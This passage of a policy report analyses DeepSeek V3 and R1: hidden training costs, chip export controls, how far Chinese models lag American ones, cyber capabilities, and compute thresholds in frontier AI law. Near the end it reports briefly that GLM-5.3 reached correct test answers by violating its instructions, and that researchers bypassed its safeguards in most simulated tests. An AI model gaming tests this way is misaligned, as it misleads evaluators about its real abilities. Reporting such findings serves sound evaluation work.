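The largest omission in chip time is probably the experiments. Developers test ideas on many small models before committing a cluster to one large run for two months. Interconnects, whose author works on open models at the research institute Ai2, reports that Ai2's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for Tülu 3. The newsletter estimates that the pretraining experiments for V3 took two to four times the computing power of the reported run. At DeepSeek's rental price, that would add $11 million to $22 million.

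DeepSeek's tables also omit the cost of some models that contributed to V3 and R1. Neither table includes the cost of training the early R1-series model that DeepSeek distilled into V3. The R1 table also leaves out an experiment before R1-Zero, in which the researchers tried their method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips. Failed runs would also be missing, though by DeepSeek's account the V3 run it counted went smoothly, so any failures came before it.

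The tables also exclude staff pay. Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and estimated that their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and allegedly offered promising candidates salaries of more than $1.3 million, about four times the reported cost of training R1. The tables don't include the cost of collecting and cleaning data, human annotation or, if the American agencies are right, answers distilled from American models.

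The most common complaint, that the figures leave out the cost of buying the chips, is only partly right. Rental prices already include a share of the purchase price, because the chips' owner has to recover it from the rent, so adding the full price of the cluster would count that share twice. But a developer that buys its chips has to pay for them up front. At $20,000 to $30,000 a chip, the range implied by Amodei's and Interconnects' figures, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to $61 million. The V3 training run included in the figures used them for less than two months, and DeepSeek could use them for other work afterwards.

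### Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending

Patel and colleagues said they were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, about ninety times the V3 figure. They put its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million for operating them. They based these estimates on their belief that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. They noted that DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading, so not all of the spending was for developing AI models. For the detailed analysis, they referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in offering numbers that nobody else has, but no obvious reason to prefer a high number to a low one.

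Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories. He took the number of chips from SemiAnalysis and said he could not be certain of it, so his estimate does not confirm theirs. Interconnects estimated that a year of operations cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. It started from published guesses about the number of chips, including one by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, and added electricity and staff. The three prominent estimates therefore share much of their evidence, which makes their agreement less significant than it seems. The general conclusion is still safer than the exact number, because even with half as many chips, DeepSeek would have had about $500 million of hardware at Amodei's prices.

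Amodei argued separately that V3's low training cost was unsurprising. He guessed that better methods and hardware were reducing the cost of training a model of given ability about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, for a few tens of millions of dollars, so on that trend an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in training cost, so a model as good as V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits what he disclosed about Sonnet.

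The result depends heavily on the first guess. In 2020 Amodei's own team estimated the yearly gain from better algorithms at 1.68 times. At that rate, with the same allowance for quality, V3 should have cost a little under a third as much as the American models, and one-eighth would be well ahead of the trend. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) gives a range for algorithmic progress that works out to between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, so a fourfold gain is possible but towards the high end. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks earlier, and both gave him an interest in V3 being unexceptional. But he knew roughly what Sonnet had cost, which few outsiders did.

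### Which cost limits the number of developers

The $5.576 million is what training another V3 would cost a company that already has the chips, the code and the staff. It is therefore some evidence of how many models an established developer can afford to train, but little evidence of how many developers there can be.

That depends more on the cost of entering the field, which for DeepSeek was probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Rinehart's speculation about Iran or a single billionaire wrongly assumed that a few million dollars was enough. But a hedge fund paid this cost without outside investors, who had shown little interest according to Patel and colleagues, and many governments and companies could find the same amount. Money alone therefore cannot explain why there were so few frontier developers in January 2025. DeepSeek also had skills that few organisations had. Interconnects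 estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done the same engineering optimisations well. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in an interview that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

The cost of entry may rise. Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, the leading companies spend the savings on better models, so being at the frontier costs more even as the cost of a given ability falls. He expected models smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He also thought R1 had appeared at an unusually favourable moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that an extra million dollars still bought large gains and several companies with strong base models could afford to compete. He expected that to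 end as companies began to spend hundreds of millions or billions on this stage. The $294,000 figure DeepSeek later disclosed fits his claim that small sums still bought large gains.

Repeating a published result costs much less still, since the imitator can download the base model and doesn't have to pay to find out what works. Interconnects expected many teams to reproduce what OpenAI had done with o1 for a tenth of the cost, because they now knew it was possible. Pretraining also gets cheaper for later developers. If costs do fall fourfold a year, the chip time for a model as good as V3 would drop from $5.6 million in December 2024 to about $350,000 two years later. But a newcomer would need equally good data and code, and DeepSeek did not release its own.

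Altman and Belfield had in mind the developers that can build the most capable models of their day. The cost of entry is high enough to keep the number of such developers small, but not high enough to exclude developers outside the West. The cost of repetition matters more to a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability, because the number of organisations that can afford a model with that ability will grow every year after the first one appears.

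Even if training can be repeated cheaply, that may not lead to many new base models. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek computing and a victory* argues that a strong free model leads other developers to stop training their own. Chinese companies whose closed models could not keep up with Meta's Llama 3 had shut down, turned to applications or published their weights, and Geopolitechs expected R1 to have the same effect on companies with closed models elsewhere. On that view, R1 reduced the number of organisations that would pay to train their own models.

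### DeepSeek's chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that complied with the rules, so the legal status of DeepSeek's chips depends on their type and when they were sold.

| Chip | American export rules for China | DeepSeek's use or alleged use |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Illegal from October 2022 | About 10,000, which High-Flyer bought in 2021; early experiments for R1 |
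| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | 2,048 for V3 and 512 for R1; about 10,000 in all, according to Patel and colleagues |
| H100 | Illegal from October 2022 | About 10,000, according to Patel and colleagues; Nvidia says none |
| H20 | Legal when R1 came out | Most of the rest of the estimated 50,000 |
| Blackwell generation | Illegal | Alleged use for models after R1 |

All the hardware DeepSeek has said it used for V3 and R1 is in the first two rows. CTV News reports that the company first acknowledged owning A100s in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market after the first round of restrictions. It has the computing power of an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions on them took effect.

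The dispute about R1-era chips is over H100s. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them and had obtained them after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Amodei pointed out that the H100 had been banned since its release, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. But Epoch AI's calculation shows that the H800 cluster DeepSeek described was large enough to train V3 and R1 without them. H100s would have helped most with the experiments that the published figures leave out.

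Nvidia may also have helped DeepSeek use the legal chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek improve its model. He quoted Nvidia's description of R1's performance as the result of "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". DeepSeek had used nearly the same words to describe its own work in the V3 report in December 2024. Nvidia may have taken the phrase from that report, so the quotation is weak evidence of how much Nvidia contributed.

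The allegations about later models concern Blackwell, the generation that followed Hopper. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a December 2025 report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a new model. According to the report, smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, waited for the inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Two months later, a senior Trump administration official made a similar accusation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) and said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips from the model.

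In November 2026 Will DePue published the first technical evidence, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A training run begins by filling the network with random numbers, and faint traces of these remain in the finished weights. DePue recovered the traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. He confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The method shows which chips created the initial weights. It is reasonable to infer that the same chips did the training, but DePue acknowledges that his analysis does not prove it.

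A match also doesn't show where the chips were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions overseas data centres as a possible source, and a Chinese company can use a chip in another country without anyone smuggling it. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that officials were worried a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire the chips through foreign subsidiaries. All this is strong evidence that Chinese companies had access to restricted chips by 2026 despite the controls, but it has no bearing on how DeepSeek trained R1.

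### R1 as evidence about chip controls

Within ten days of R1's release, some commentators were citing it as proof that the chip controls had failed, and others as proof that the United States needed them more than ever. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls failed, partly because there was a thriving black market and companies could rent chips in other countries. Its more fundamental argument, similar to Rinehart's, is that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to find efficient methods, so the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among Brookings' unrestricted donors, though Brookings says donors do not influence its findings. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) agrees that the constraints encouraged innovation in areas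 that richer companies had neglected.

Part of DeepSeek's engineering was a response to the restricted chips. Epoch AI calculated that sending tokens to the right experts on other chips could alone have taken more than 11 days of V3's 55-day run, and that all the traffic between experts might have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided this delay by transferring data while the chips were calculating and by keeping much of the traffic between chips joined by fast connections. Those connections are less than half as fast on an H800 as on an H100. These techniques mainly recovered performance that the export rules had taken away, so it is hard to call them a benefit of the rules. Other innovations, such as a more compact way of storing the model's working memory, would have been just as useful on unrestricted chips.

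Amodei thought DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so he denied that the controls were the main reason for its inventiveness. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the controls, remarked that nobody would expect Meta or OpenAI to do better with 90% less computing power. A shortage of chips may well have led DeepSeek to focus on efficiency, but that does not mean it would have built worse models with more chips. Liang's complaint about the bans suggests he did not think it would have.

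The foundation's explanation is that the controls work with a delay. They took full effect only in October 2023, when the United States closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell H800s. A new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver, so in January 2025 American companies were only beginning to receive chips much better than those DeepSeek already had. The foundation expected the disadvantage to grow as American hardware improved and Chinese stockpiles aged. Patel and colleagues also attributed DeepSeek's large stock mainly to the slowness of the controls.

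The facts about V3 and R1 favor this side of the argument. DeepSeek trained both models on chips that Nvidia had sold legally under the first version of the rules, so R1 shows what a skilled company could do with those chips, but not what it would do without them. Brookings' other two points, about smuggling and rented chips, did not depend on R1.

But supporters of the delayed-effect theory can explain away any Chinese success by saying that the developer was still using old chips, so the theory needs a date by which the effect should appear. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, judged early in 2025 that it was too early for a verdict and called the introduction of Blackwell the first major test. Rhodium expected Blackwell to be the dominant platform outside China by 2026, which would leave Chinese developers with increasingly outdated hardware if the controls worked.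 It also warned that China might make more of its own chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had reportedly raised the share of usable chips in its production of Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40%, although these processors depended on memory from South Korea that the United States had begun to restrict.

DePue's findings suggest that the export controls did not work as intended, because by 2026 several of the leading Chinese developers they were meant to stop had apparently obtained Blackwell chips. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that these developers would have had little reason to get the banned chips if Chinese chips had been good enough.

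For Amodei, the important question was how many chips got through. He thought the controls were meant to deny China millions of chips, and had never been meant to stop it from getting a few tens of thousands. He argued that a billion dollars of trade could be hidden, but that $10 billion would be hard to hide. This now looks too optimistic. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in September 2026 on sales to China worth billions of dollars, and an Outlook India headline referred to a $12 billion supply network. If $12 billion is the value of the chips that reached Chinese companies, it is more than Amodei thought could easily be hidden. But even at $20,000 a chip, the price implied by his estimate for the older generation, it would buy 600,000 chips, still short of millions.

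Far fewer chips are enough to cast doubt on the assumption that frontier AI has few developers. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips for V3's final run and perhaps 50,000 for everything it did, so controls that succeeded by Amodei's standard would still leave room for several capable developers in China. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted stricter chip controls, but it expected models at the level of 2024's frontier to spread whatever governments did. It thought that safety rules based on licensing the release of such models would probably fail, and that governments should prepare defences against misuse instead.

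## How far DeepSeek and other followers trail the leaders

A company that reaches OpenAI's level of ability a few months later may still weaken the assumption that frontier AI has few developers. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was well behind it in factual knowledge. Since then, the best Chinese models have stayed roughly two to ten months behind the best American ones. The range is wide mostly because people measured different things.

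### R1's scores against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI dated 17 December 2024, 34 days before R1's release. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, among others:

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | Repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
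| Aider Polyglot (%) | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (%) | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

In mathematics, R1 matched the version of o1 released five weeks earlier. Their AIME 2024 scores differed by 0.6 percentage points, less than a fifth of one problem on the 30-problem test. But o1 was clearly better at science questions and code editing, and far better at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 also scored below the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was released eight months before R1 and scored 38.2%.

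DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because, it said, OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. The two companies may therefore have tested under different conditions. Some of the test questions may also have been in R1's training data. In mathematics alone, DeepSeek removed about six million texts from the pretraining data because they shared a run of ten words or symbols with test material. It acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 might be contaminated.

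Chatbot Arena, a website that DeepSeek did not control, gave a similar result. Its visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the site's ranking adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. These votes measure which answers people like, so they are a weaker test of ability on hard problems.

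"Near-frontier" was a fair description of R1 on problems with checkable answers, which its training had rewarded, but it overstated R1's abilities as a general-purpose model. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it did worse when a prompt contained worked examples. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small version of its next reasoning model.

### Independent tests in autumn 2025

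CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025 and found that they trailed American models in performance, security, adoption and even cost, although low cost had been much of R1's appeal. According to GovConExec, it compared R1, a May update of R1, and the newer V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The American models did better on almost all 19 benchmarks, and the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

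The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Because his department wants to promote that message, it is not an ideal judge, but other evidence fits its finding. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months. That gap is compatible with CAISI's result. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, three months corresponded to about seven points, similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and a generation of models can easily make a 20% difference in the number of tasks solved.

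DeepSeek also faced competition at home. In November 2025, ten months after R1, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

### Turning scores into months

CAISI's comparison gives the size of the gap on one date. To express a gap as a lag, an analyst takes the follower's score and looks for the earliest leading model that scored at least as high:

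lag = release date of the follower's model − release date of the first leading model with an equal or higher score

*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. It finds that DeepSeek V3 scored the same as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from 2026, equalled Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. These are the widest and narrowest gaps in its record.

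In *Prediction*, Dborin describes a variant that counts how long ago closed models, whose weights are not published, reached the level of the best open-weight model available. This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. If a model was three months behind at release and no better open-weight model has come out two months later, the lag is five months. Two analysts who agree on a model's score can therefore report different lags.

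Both methods use publication dates, so they may understate the lag, since a leading company may have had a model for months before announcing it. A lag in months also doesn't show how much the leaders improved in that time. When they improve slowly, a difference of one or two points can add months to the lag. When they make a large jump, a follower can be much less capable even though its lag is still short.

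### One model with several lags

The Chinese company Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Several groups tested it, including UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI. Their results put the same model anywhere from three to seven months behind:

| Measurement | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
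| UK AISI, narrow cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| UK AISI, long cybersecurity exercises | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

The lag is probably longer on long tasks because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets 98% of individual steps right and another gets 95%. If a task needs 30 steps in a row and each step succeeds or fails independently, the first model finishes about 55% of the time and the second about 21%. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but in the same direction. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 did best on short, bounded tasks. The harder tests involved multi-stage attacks and open-ended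 searches for flaws in real software.

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or because the questions are all over the web. If so, their scores exaggerate what their models can do. A more innocent explanation is that followers concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure and neglect others, so they really are close to the leaders in the tested skills.

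A test on IKEA furniture assembly gives some support to the innocent explanation, since few developers are likely to have trained for it. Models had to reason about 60 photographs from three builds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. So followers were further behind on this obscure skill than on general indices, but still improving.

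Old tests make developers look close in ability. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Z.ai reports scores between 85.0% and 88.8% for seven models from six companies. These scores are so close that their order is weak evidence of which models are more capable.

### The lag since January 2025

In January 2025 Amodei judged that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Two measures fit this estimate well. V3 averages 94.1 on four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis's comparison, and GPT-4o, then seven months old, averages 95.5. The Artificial Analysis index puts the lag at the 9.8 months mentioned above. The estimate doesn't cover R1, which was released a month after V3 and came much closer to the leaders.

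Two analyses disagree about how the gap changed next. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around R1's release, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it shrank from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half months. They disagree partly because they start from different points. V3 and R1 appeared only a month apart, but there was a jump in capability between them. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from private tests, which only *How far behind are open models?* includes.

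Epoch AI's averages for the lag can also mislead if read as a trend. It reported three months in October 2025, seven in January 2026 and four in May 2026. The figures differ because they measured different things, not because followers fell back over the winter and recovered in the spring. The January figure covered Chinese models since 2023, including the years before DeepSeek became a serious competitor. The October and May figures compared open-weight models with the best closed ones, and the May figure covered only the months since January 2026.

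In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on its cybersecurity index.

Dborin had predicted that someone would release an open-weight model at the frontier on 3 December 2026. That month Sebastian Raschka, who writes on how language models work, calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still about three months behind. He put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

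R1 was not a fluke. For almost two years, followers have stayed about three or four months behind the leaders on broad public tests and six to ten months behind on many private, long or unfamiliar ones. The figures give no good reason to expect the gap to close soon, and no sign that American companies are pulling further ahead. Their rivals have kept close through some mixture of engineering, distillation and smuggled chips.

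### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Governments worry most about the lag in cybersecurity, where Chinese developers may have come closest in 2026 to a capability that an American company had thought too dangerous to release widely. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its researchers describe as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a computer) from start to finish without human help. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

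Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety. *GLM-5.3*, the description published with the weights, calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments, so at least some of the improvement was intentional.

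Z.ai's own scores show parity in one skill and a large gap in another:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting real flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, of 869 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 could find known flaws as well as the leading public models could, but it was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. Still, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found in its own evaluation that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, and Z.ai achieved the whole improvement through further training in about two months.

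The comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's report of 29 September. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and that Mythos Preview built 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 2.3 points for independent attempts, so the two models were about equally good on this test.

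CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues report that it found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This finding independently supports the claim that the model was strong, but it ranks GLM-5.3 only among open-weight models, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview.

The often-quoted lag of five months runs from the announcement of Mythos Preview to Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3. The models themselves were announced about four months apart. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 does not necessarily contradict these figures, because much depends on where the count begins. Counting back from October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, leads to a time when Mythos Preview was new or about to appear, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release leads to the closed models of January or February. An index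 also averages many tests, so a model can match another at building one kind of exploit but do worse overall.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it had justified restricting the release of Mythos Preview by predicting that other models would soon have the same ability, so evidence of parity helps its case. But Epoch AI found something similar on a real target. It used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

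There is also reason to be careful with this model's high scores. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but reached some correct answers in other tests by violating its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A test that checks only the answer will count those answers as successes.

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 differed much more in who could use them. Anthropic selected Mythos Preview's users, while anyone could download GLM-5.3 within weeks of its announcement. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

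The consequences are still uncertain. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, saw little public evidence of serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights became available, according to Blanco. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China describes how attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If that account is right, the attackers did not need the best model available.

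The two committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. The tests by UK AISI and Epoch AI suggest that the gap is still about six months, but GLM-5.3 raised doubts about whether a gap of that length is safe.

### How many lead and how many follow

Very few companies build the most capable models. Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models in 2025 and described the market for open-weight models as far more crowded. Four is slightly fewer than the five to ten companies that Belfield expected international governance to cover.

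Many more companies can reach a given level within a year of the leaders. Since the start of 2025, at least six have done so:

| Follower | Country | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Moonshot | China | Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 3 months behind |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 was 3 to 7 months behind, depending on the test |
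| MiniMax | China | *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists it among the close followers |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max scored 1739 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, against 1743 for Fable 5 |
| Amazon | United States | Raschka put Ergo about 6 months behind |

Adding the four leaders gives about ten companies, half of them Chinese. This is a minimum, because it includes only companies with a usable published comparison. The evidence is weakest for Alibaba because one test cannot establish general parity, though Qwen3.8-Max also scored close to the American models on several other tests in Z.ai's table.

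A regulator worried only about the most capable model in the world needs to watch about four companies. If it is worried about a fixed level of ability, such as building exploits as well as Mythos Preview, it also has to watch every follower that reaches that level.

The number of followers depends partly on how long backers are willing to fund them. High-Flyer could fund DeepSeek's early work itself, but Z.ai has turned to the stock market. It raised about $558 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, about a hundred times what DeepSeek reported for V3's training run. The $558 million figure comes from Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that cites The Decoder.

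Interconnects noted that users concentrate on very few of the many open-weight models, so most developers cannot expect to earn much from them. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them going. The committees were arguing for American countermeasures, and losses are common among American AI companies too. But if the committees are right about the subsidies, commercial failure may not reduce the number of followers as quickly as it would in an ordinary market.

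Followers can also save money by using the same base model for longer. Z.ai did not have to pretrain a new network for GLM-5.3, which made it much cheaper to stay close to the leaders for another few months. If the leaders keep building better base models, a follower eventually has to pay for another large pretraining run or start from someone else's published weights.

The cost falls much further for anyone who only wants to use the model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Once that happens, the number of companies that can train such a model matters less, because anyone with a suitable gaming computer can run one.

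## Whether legal definitions of a frontier developer cover DeepSeek

A follower such as DeepSeek has duties under frontier AI laws only if the laws' definitions cover it. Most of these definitions depend on training compute, and DeepSeek used only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train R1, roughly a third of the European Union's threshold and one twenty-eighth of the usual American one. None of the six main American and European rules written between 2023 and 2026 would have covered R1 automatically, and only the EU's lets a regulator include such a model anyway. DeepSeek's 2026 models may have passed the European threshold, but probably not the American one.

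### The training compute of V3 and R1

A widely used rule estimates the compute that pretraining takes:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and training performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters that process a token count. N for V3 is therefore the 37 billion active parameters, and Liu and colleagues give D as 14.8 trillion:

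6 × 37 × 10^9 = 2.22 × 10^11 operations per token

2.22 × 10^11 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

If the formula counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, the result would be 6.0 × 10^25, well above the EU's threshold. V3 is below the threshold only because most of its parameters are inactive for any given token.

The rule leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a long text to one another, and the extra work of training V3 to predict more than one token at a time. It also covers only pretraining, but the later stages can be estimated from DeepSeek's GPU hours. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU hours, which works out to about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per hour. At that rate, the 119,000 hours of training on longer texts add 1.5 × 10^23 operations, and the 147,000 hours that DeepSeek reported for R1 add 1.8 × 10^23. That brings the total to about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

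The figure for R1's own training is probably too high. R1-Zero, which took more than two-thirds of those hours, wrote about 5.3 million responses. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, writing them (two operations per parameter and token) and then training on them (six) would take about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of what its hours suggest. Chips do much less arithmetic per hour when a model is writing text one token at a time. Epoch AI calculated that V3's training used about 23% of the arithmetic the chips could theoretically have done. Even if DeepSeek had trained R1 at 100%, R1's training would have added 7.9 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 4.2 × 10^24, which is less than half of 10^25.

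Counting DeepSeek's experiments would change the result. Interconnects estimated that the experiments took two to four times the computing power of V3's reported run, which would bring the project's total to between about 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations. But the laws measure the training of a model, not the research behind it. The broadest wording is in Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote. It counts activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but does not mention experiments on other models.

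### R1 under six rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Even if the order had stayed in force, R1 would have fallen far below the threshold. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations at the rate it achieved for V3.

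California's SB 1047 combined the same compute threshold with a cost threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives as $100 million. By DeepSeek's account, V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million, so R1 would have fallen below the cost threshold as well as the compute one. DeepSeek had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware, but that would not have counted, because the bill measured the cost of training a particular model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, less than four months before R1 was released. He objected, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

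The EU's AI Act classes the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. R1's training took slightly more than a third of that number.

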